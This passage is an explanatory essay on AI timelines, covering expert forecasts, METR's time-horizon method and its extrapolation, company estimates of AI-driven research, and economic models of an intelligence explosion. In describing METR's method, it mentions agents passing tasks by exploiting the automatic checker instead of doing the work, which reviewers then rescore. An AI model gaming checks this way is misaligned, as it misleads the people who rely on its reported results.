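The national security group consists largely of current and former US officials. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) invited 350 people through professional networks and recommendations, and 111 completed the survey. The researchers acknowledge that their sample may contain too many people who already see AI as an important policy issue. The project was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned against building superintelligence without broad scientific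 agreement that it is safe.

They also report that 80% of respondents "expect" AGI-like systems by 2035, meaning that 80% chose 2035 or earlier as their best guess, not that they gave AGI an 80% chance by then. The definition does not cover cost or reliability, so respondents could have pictured very different machines. Twenty respondents thought the further step to superintelligence would never happen, and a few rejected both terms as unhelpful for policy.

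The 59 safety leaders were attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on catastrophic risks. Half of them gave a year between 2031 and 2036 as the point when the chance reaches 50%, and 73% gave 2035 or earlier. Their definition included manual jobs, and some said they would have given earlier dates for computer work alone. They were therefore forecasting broader automation than LEAP's experts were, yet they expected it more than twenty years sooner.

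Much of that difference could come from who chooses to join these groups. Suppose that of 1,000 people who know about AI, 300 expect AGI by 2035 and 700 expect it later. If the 300 are five times as likely to make AI safety their career, because the problem seems more urgent to them, then about 68% of those who enter the field will expect AGI by 2035, even though nobody has learned anything new or changed their mind. A meeting of the field's leaders is even more selective, because the organisers choose whom to invite and people tend to rise among colleagues who share their outlook.

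The early dates could be right despite this selection. People who work on AI safety read the evidence closely, and some may have entered the field because the evidence persuaded them. But the 59 people know one another's arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views separately. LEAP's panel is also selected, for prominence, which doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. In its first three waves, though, the computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, so the results don't seem to depend much on the mix of professions.

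### Two founders of Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, expect AGI sooner than any of these groups. In October 2026, *The Free Press Journal* reported that Hassabis expected it within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed a test in which an AI is trained only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

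On 25 November, according to the news site Digg, Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. He means an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive work that people can typically do. That is a much lower standard than rediscovering general relativity, and lower than LEAP's standard of outperforming nine in ten professionals in every desk job. Because the standards differ, Legg's forecast for 2027 and the LEAP experts' forecast for the 2050s could both be right.

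Like the company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, Legg and Hassabis have inside knowledge and a stake in the answer, and they have spent much of their careers trying to build AGI. Murphy and colleagues noted in 2025 that leaders of the top AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and that most of LEAP's experts rejected those dates. Legg's forecast has a probability and an early deadline, so people will be able to judge it in about a year. Hassabis's timescale is harder to score because it has no probability.

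### How accurate the forecasters have been

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but many of the same people have made shorter forecasts that have come due. Epoch scored the AI Digest volunteers on their predictions for the end of 2025:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
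| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

They did well on most of the test scores but badly on the last two rows, which are about AI's effects in the world. People who expected AI to transform the world within five years underestimated how fast its sales would grow. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch puts the true figure at about $6.4 billion. Tripling that, as the more optimistic forecasters might have done, gives $19.2 billion, still far too low.

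The volunteers' forecasts of the test results were about right, but this doesn't show that the world is on track for HLMI in 2030, which the AI Futures Project suggests would be a naive reading. Epoch found that people who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the tests about as well as those who expected it by then, and if anything slightly better. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who has argued that HLMI is several decades away, agree on test results a year ahead but disagree about what those results mean.

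LEAP's experts have been too cautious in forecasting AI test scores. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hardest problems on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader of that report replied that the set had only 15 problems, so the score amounted to five correct answers. The sample is small, but the error is consistent with the institute's earlier finding that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

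Much the same happened with time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

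The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. It scored 169 participants in a 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. 80,000 Hours says AI researchers' past estimates were also too pessimistic.

Most of these errors came from expecting progress to be slower than it was, which is a reason to move LEAP's AGI date earlier. They don't show how far to move it, because the definition requires AI to beat strong professionals in *every* desk job. A forecaster could be five years late on a programming test and still be right about the last few occupations.

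The most striking miss concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. In August and September 2025, when only one had been solved, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve another, or substantially help to solve it, by 2040. The median expert gave a 60% chance, with a quarter giving less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how prime numbers are distributed.

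The proof is consistent with a 60% forecast, but it came surprisingly soon, about fourteen months after the survey closed. If a forecaster spread a 60% chance over the period to 2040 at a constant yearly risk, only about 7% would fall in those fourteen months. For a forecaster who gave 81%, the figure would be about 12%. Both figures would be lower for anyone who expected AI's chances to improve with time. Even the optimists would probably not have expected a proof in 2026.

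Respondents to the 2023 survey had expected HLMI to arrive before AI produced such a proof without further human help, but the Riemann proof came first. This could mean that human-level AI is closer than they thought, or that advanced mathematics is easier for AI than much ordinary work. Mathematics has the advantage over nursing or management that a computer can often check whether an answer is correct.

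Skill at predicting technical progress may not carry over to politics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews the claims in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Most of its technical predictions held up, including that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, and that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. But it was mostly wrong about politics, international relations and culture. Nardo argues that this is because forecasters did well on AI by extending steady trends on graphs, and politics has few such trends.

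## Measured abilities and what extending the trend implies

The graph AI forecasters extend most often is METR's time-horizon chart, which plots the length of task that leading models can complete against each model's release date. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They calculated that if this trend continued and the results carried over to real software work, AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years.

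### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people on each task, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to finish self-contained tasks as fast as they can. Each task has a result that a program can check. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that takes one engineer an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took during quality checks.

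An AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it run commands and see the results, then tries each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting the checker instead of doing the work, and rescore them. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, which gives a chance of success for a task of any length:

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵇ]

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t equals h, and 80% when (t/h)ᵇ equals one quarter. If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and b is 1, its 80% horizon is 3 hours and its 99% horizon is about seven minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

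The horizon describes how hard a task is, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Doing many short tasks in a row does not count as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one.

A 50% horizon averages over tasks on which a model's success rate can vary widely. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would not help with the third it always failed.

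### The latest results

These are 50% horizons for some well-known models:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

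The last figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published for METR on 20 November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizons are much shorter at 80% success, where the preview of Anthropic's Mythos that METR measured in May reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

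The recent figures are rough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.6 a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test has few very long tasks and that the models now complete nearly all of it. In January, METR (2026) had human completion times for only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. When it added the Mythos preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update includes much longer tasks, but METR has had to estimate how long people would need for them.

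The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. If those times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger engineers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional.

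Another problem is that doublings may not all be equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, finds that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Part of the early growth may therefore reflect an easier range of tasks, though that wouldn't explain why growth has since sped up.

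### Extending the line

To extend the trend, a forecaster counts the doublings between the present horizon and a target, and multiplies by the doubling time:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

A working month is about 167 hours. From the 3.1 hours that the Mythos preview reached at 80% success, that is 5.75 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours is 9.3 doublings away. Counting from May 2026, the latest doubling time and the long-run one of 196 days, which METR (2026) reported in January, give these dates for an 80% horizon:

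| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (latest) | 21 months: early 2028 | 34 months: early 2029 |
| 6.4 months (long-run) | 37 months: mid-2029 | 60 months: mid-2031 |

The dates are earlier at a 50% success rate. If GPT-6 Astra could do 40-hour tasks in September, a month-long horizon is about two doublings beyond that. It would arrive in spring 2027 at the most recent doubling rate.

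Errors in the starting figure have little effect on the projected dates. If the true horizon in May was 2.3 times shorter, the dates would be about four months later at the latest rate and eight months later at the long-run rate. Even if the doubling time lengthened to 22 months, six times the latest figure, the 80% horizon would still reach a working month by the end of 2036.

A month-long horizon on METR's tasks does not amount to human-level AI, and METR itself warns against reading even an eight-hour horizon as the ability to automate all jobs. METR bases a task's length on how long it takes people who are new to it. An employee who already knows the code and the colleagues who wrote it might need a fraction of that time, so a "month" here is closer to a month of work by a new contractor.

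METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, and none requires manual labor. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that agents' success dropped substantially when it judged the result as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. A program that passes every test may still be one that no team would want to maintain. Few jobs have goals clear enough for a program to check, and many involve persuading other people or finding out what they want.

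Extending the line to other kinds of work assumes that their horizons are similar, which METR doesn't expect. It found similar growth in other fields but very different starting points, and thinks horizons across all economically valuable tasks will range over several orders of magnitude. If an essential part of a job has a horizon 100 times shorter than METR's but growing as fast, it lags by 6.6 doublings, which is two years at the latest rate and three and a half at the long-run rate.

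Reliability also matters, because an agent that succeeds at 80% of month-long projects has only about a 7% chance of completing twelve in a row. A company might accept that level of reliability where failures are obvious and the work is easy to repeat, but a hospital would not. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), a reanalysis of METR's early data, considers whether agents might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. If they did, an agent that succeeded at 80% of 3.1-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about eight minutes.

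### Mathematics and physics

In mathematics, AI has already done work that most people would expect to take more than a month. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists several other important open problems that agents have solved, including a well-known conjecture about random networks. In some cases the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical expertise, so the ideas can't have come from them. Still, a list of solved problems doesn't show how many attempts failed, and solving a famous problem doesn't test whether agents can formulate the question themselves.

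To measure a success rate, Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from experts across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring fields considerably longer. One problem is to work out the four-dimensional counterpart of a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions. An agent has to find the paper, adapt the equations, write a program to solve them and extract a number. GPT-6 Astra, with web search, got 49 of the 50 final answers right at an average cost of about $2.30. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 46 right. Several more of Astra's answers seemed wrong at first because of errors in the experts' own solutions.

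The test has weaknesses. Each agent attempted the problems only once, some contributors had used AI to help solve their problems, and the team graded only the final answer. The larger limitation is that the problems are what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist applies known techniques to extend an existing result. The physicists also reported, from experience and conversations rather than measurements, that agents are poor at dropping an intractable problem for an easier and equally interesting one, that they dwell on dull details when asked to propose new problems, and that they had yet to make a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

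High-level machine intelligence also has to be cheaper than human workers. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of physics research from beginning to end, Astra at its highest setting averaged 1.7 hours and $27 per attempt. That is far less than a physicist's wages for a project, but it is the cost of one attempt, whether or not it succeeds.

### Choosing experiments

Physicists use the word "taste" for the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of this ability in AI research. They wrote eight open-ended problems, such as choosing data to train a language model on, and recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The expert or the model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same separate AI wrote the code for everybody,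 so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison.

Jaffe and Sherburn scored each participant by the computing time needed to reach a given result. If the best expert on a task needs 40 hours on a graphics processor and a model reaches the same score in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The uncertainty is large because there were only eight tasks, and the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

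The efficiency of the best models, meaning how quickly they reach good results, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But Jaffe and Sherburn found no such acceleration in the quality of the models' final results, which has doubled relative to the experts' about every 14.6 months since 2023. Quoting only the three-month figure leaves out the slower trend from the same runs.

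The models also had the advantage, which working researchers often lack, of a fixed problem and a score soon after each experiment. For its November update, METR gave models the more open task of designing new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who was about to join the Berkeley faculty, welcomed such tests and was not surprised by the results. TasteVal and METR's exercise both concern research judgement, and the most obvious difference is whether the model receives a score showing how it is doing.

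### What the companies count

The leading companies can watch AI do real research, which outsiders mostly can't. Each counts something different:

| Company | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research tasks of two to four human hours that agents completed without help | 46% in October 2026, 23% in March |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development work that Claude led, under human supervision | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February |
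| Google DeepMind | Code changes that still needed a person to steer or contribute | About 88%, reported in October 2026 |

The OpenAI figures are the company's own estimates, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. It ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In September, OpenAI had announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Sometimes completing a task of that length is different from completing most such tasks alone, as the October figures illustrate.

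Anthropic published its 26% estimate in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so an error they share with the model being rated could go unnoticed. "Leading" a piece of work is also a looser standard than finishing it unaided.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal index of AI capability had risen steadily. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

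An outside assessment of Anthropic reached a different conclusion. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's staff examined internal evidence there and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to the research. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits, at Anthropic's request, most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. Anthropic and Google may really differ, or they may be measuring progress differently.

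The writer Ramez Naam thinks that the companies' data discredit METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared the 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with those that a general index of AI ability would predict on METR's scale. The prediction for the best model on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

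This is a serious objection to treating METR's horizons as descriptions of ordinary work, though the exact ratios deserve less weight. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours was converted from another index, not measured by METR. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons other than length, such as a missing permission or a request that nobody could fulfil. If 15% of real tasks are like that, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam considers the possibility of impossible tasks among the replies to the argument.

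Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. Progress was faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October (35%) than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23%), so the task length they could manage at a similar success rate more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. An 80% horizon that started at 12 minutes in October would reach a working month in late 2029 at METR's latest rate, or around the end of 2031 at its long-run rate. It could take far longer if Naam is right that dependable work improves much more slowly.

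### What remains untested

Together, these measures cover programming, cybersecurity, mathematical proof, scientific calculation and the design of experiments with quick results. On much of this work, the best models now match or exceed experts when someone else has set the problem and a computer can check the answer. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development". The article's figures support this view, because even at a company that builds the models and knows how to use them, the models still need some help with more than half of the tasks that take a person a morning.

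These tests leave out much of a community nurse's job. AI that can do research-level physics can probably learn to spot a dangerous combination of drugs. Deciding which patient needs a doctor today is harder to test, because the notes are incomplete and the nurse may never learn whether a different decision would have been better. The tests also don't measure how well an AI calms a frightened relative, changes a dressing, or gets better at one job over several months among the same colleagues. AI might already do some of these things well, but the horizon chart can't show when it could do each of them.

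AI research is much closer to what the tests measure. It consists largely of writing code, running experiments and reading numbers off a screen. AI could therefore become very good at research while still unable to do the nurse's job, and then help engineers build the systems that can.

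## Models of how fast the rest could follow, and the case for a longer wait

When AI does AI research, each improvement gives a company a better researcher, which could make the next improvement come sooner. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

Economists and AI researchers have since built models of this feedback, and in most of them the explosion is possible but far from certain. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI reaches expert level at roughly today's running costs, the computing power one leading company already has could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands. The group, which includes Bengio, Hinton and OpenAI's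 Jakub Pachocki, concentrates on software because a company can use a better program almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

### A simple model of the feedback

Suppose that AI does all the research and that the stock of computers stays fixed. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a given computer can do with it, and let R be all the research input so far. Then

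A = R^r

dR/dt = c × A

where c is a constant. The first equation turns accumulated research into better software, and r is the percentage gain in A from 1% more accumulated research. The second makes research input grow in proportion to A, because better software does more research on the same machines. Together they give the growth rate of A:

(dA/dt) / A = r × c × A^(1 − 1/r)

If r is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and A grows at a steady rate. If r is 1.2, the exponent is one sixth, so each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 12% and the next doubling takes about 11% less time. If r is 0.8, the exponent is minus one quarter, and each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last.

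These small differences add up. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better, and if the first takes six months, the total time is as follows:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12.3 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 1.7 years |

Taken literally, the model with r at 1.2 reaches infinity after about four and a half years, so something outside the model would have to stop the growth. The pace of research could still jump sharply with r below 1, because adding millions of AI researchers to a few thousand people would speed up research straight away. The value of r only determines whether the pace then rises or fades.

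### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, using historical data from three subfields of AI. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses about 1.25, a value taken from earlier work on software for tasks such as computer vision and chess. It also allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in one of the two numbers behind that value.

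The uncertainty is easy to see from how people estimate r. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that when growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Most of the estimates of efficiency growth that they list lie between threefold and tenfold a year, though one puts it at only 2.5-fold for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two to three times a year, and the total supply of AI chips about 3.3 times. Putting threefold and tenfold growth into the formula gives very different answers:

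| Efficiency growth per year | r if effort grows 2.5 times a year, like staff | r if effort grows 3.3 times a year, like chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 10 times | 2.5 | 1.9 |

In practice, research effort combines staff and computing power, and nobody outside the companies knows the proportions. The estimates also describe only past research. The easiest ideas may now be gone, and a million AI systems doing research might duplicate one another's work more than a thousand people did.

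Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. That result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is growing at the start. In the simple model, if efficiency is growing tenfold a year, the pace rises tenfold in 10 months with r at 1.9 and in 28 months with r at 1.2. If efficiency is growing threefold a year, it takes 21 months with r at 1.9 and nearly five years with r at 1.2.

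AI doesn't yet do all the research, so r alone isn't enough to tell whether the feedback sustains itself today. To find out, Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each one-point rise on Epoch's index of AI capability raises the productivity of AI research. They calculate that the feedback would sustain itself at 15% per point, and estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in productivity, short of the fourfold gain needed for the feedback to sustain itself.

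This estimate dates from September, before METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. The two findings are compatible because AI can speed up research substantially while the overall acceleration still depends on companies buying more chips and hiring more people. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the return per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

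### What could slow the research itself

Computing power is the most serious candidate for a bottleneck. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Extra researchers could substitute for computing power if having twice as many good ones let a laboratory choose its experiments so well that it learned nearly twice as much, but not if they mostly waited for processors.

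Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this as a number, the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that adding AI researchers cannot raise. An explosion on fixed hardware would then require ideas to generate further ideas so fast that even a constant number of human researchers would have produced one, and that did not happen. If it is above 1, a software explosion looks at least possible. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the number, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Much depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in the largest models. They sometimes can, and AI may get better at extrapolating from them. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 already used computing power for experiments more efficiently than the experts did.

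Research may also include tasks that only people can do. If people still have to do a tenth of the work and can't do it any faster, research can't speed up more than tenfold, however many copies of the AI are running. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this limit. In its model, greater efficiency allows more copies of the AI to run, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. An intelligence explosion requires sufficient returns from both, so strong returns from one can't make up for weak returns from the other. The model also suggests that the human bottleneck need not last if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks fast enough.

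Training takes time too. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can last three months or more. If every advance needed a new run, there could be at most four generations a year, whatever the value of r. Companies can partly avoid this limit by improving an existing model after its main training, though nobody knows how much improvement that allows.

In his summary of METR's assessment of Anthropic, Mowshowitz stresses that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is good evidence that such limits aren't preventing acceleration yet. But Anthropic's computing power was growing at the time, so the assessment doesn't show what would happen if computing power stayed fixed. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that more computing power for experiments probably caused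 some of the acceleration. If so, that part will last only as long as companies can keep adding chips.

### From AI research to other work

Explosive progress in AI research might not extend to other work, such as community nursing. Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, points out that they concern the automation of AI research and don't show that AI would then become superhuman at everything else. Many people who expect a long wait think the obstacle comes after AI research is automated, when AI needs data from fields where success is hard to define.

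Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which are useful across the economy. Narrow capabilities can speed up their own improvement while broad ones lag. An AI researcher can try a change to a program, see within hours whether it helped, and learn from thousands of such attempts. A nurse rarely gets such feedback and can't repeat a patient's week to test a different decision. Data from the internet won't make up for the missing feedback either. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 its supply will fall short of what even today's pace requires.

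Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. He debated Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November. Patel summarises Erdil as giving a probability of around 20% that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, though Erdil himself said "10-20%" over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040.

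Erdil doubts that better AI could keep getting large gains from a fixed pool of computers and a roughly fixed amount of real data. He thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence that ten years of progress would happen in six months. His scepticism is moderate, since a median of 2040 leaves a substantial chance of full automation by the end of 2036, and AGI in Bengio's sense, which excludes physical work, could come earlier.

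Kokotajlo gives the explosion more than a 50% chance. He replies that today's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person to learn the same thing, are research problems that automated researchers would work on. He expects the result to be AI that learns quickly from all sorts of experience. If he is right, AI could learn nursing from the experience a trainee nurse gets, without millions of examples. That is a better answer to the argument about data than any trend in test scores. But it relies on a discovery that nobody has made yet, and even fast research could fail to produce it.

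Patel shortened his own forecast that month. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

One reason was the companies' own evidence that AI was speeding up their research. Another was mathematics, where AI went from failing school competitions in 2024 to solving the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI was automating proofs, but there was very little evidence that it could ask powerful questions or find new fields. Patel answered that AI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians want to understand,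 so settling many conjectures may not help them much, but an AI company will use a training method that works even if nobody understands why.

He also thinks somebody persistent enough could find many useful methods by combining known ideas. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design that most language models are based on. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that people could have invented it two years earlier.

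The comparison with mathematics is weakest on checking results. A computer can verify a formal proof cheaply, whereas a company may have to pay for a very large training run to learn whether a method works at full scale. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel also concedes that models' poor ability to learn on the job makes them less productive at other work, and he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. His forecast of expert-level AI in every field therefore depends on automated research fixing that weakness, as Kokotajlo's does.

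Physical work would probably take even longer to automate, because even very intelligent AI would have to wait for laboratory experiments, factories and supplies of unusual materials. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replies that AI could also speed up the design and production of hardware, and that a year might be long enough for this to make a substantial difference. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Lifting a frail patient safely is much harder, and HLMI and full automation of labor both require machines that can do such work.

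### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known argument for gradual change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that inventing a method, building useful products and getting people to adopt them are separate stages, each with its own speed limit. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had rearranged the buildings and the work around them, which took about forty years. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in driving or medicine, developers also have to learn from real use, which they can't safely rush.

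Many economists expect something similar. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that the average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The median economist nonetheless forecast growth not far above its usual rate. Respondents' reasons included adoption lags and possible infrastructure shortages. Asked to assume rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists forecast annual growth of about 3.5%, which would double the size of an economy in about twenty years.

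That forecast is hard to reconcile with the scenario, since machines that could do most work would amount to an enormous new workforce. Other economists disagree. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in work that Karger and colleagues review, gave roughly even odds to explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. The AI Futures Project points out that the leading AI companies' sales were about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025 and growing about fourfold annually. At that rate, they would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The project admits there is "something silly" about this calculation, because every earlier fast-growing technology business eventually levelled off.

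A better reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI companies are the first users of their own models, and they don't need a hospital's approval or a new factory to use a better one in their research. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is therefore persuasive about when AI will change nursing, but much less so about when a laboratory will have a system that could do the thinking part of a nurse's job. Only a failure of the feedback inside the laboratory, or a shortage of data from outside it, would delay that system.

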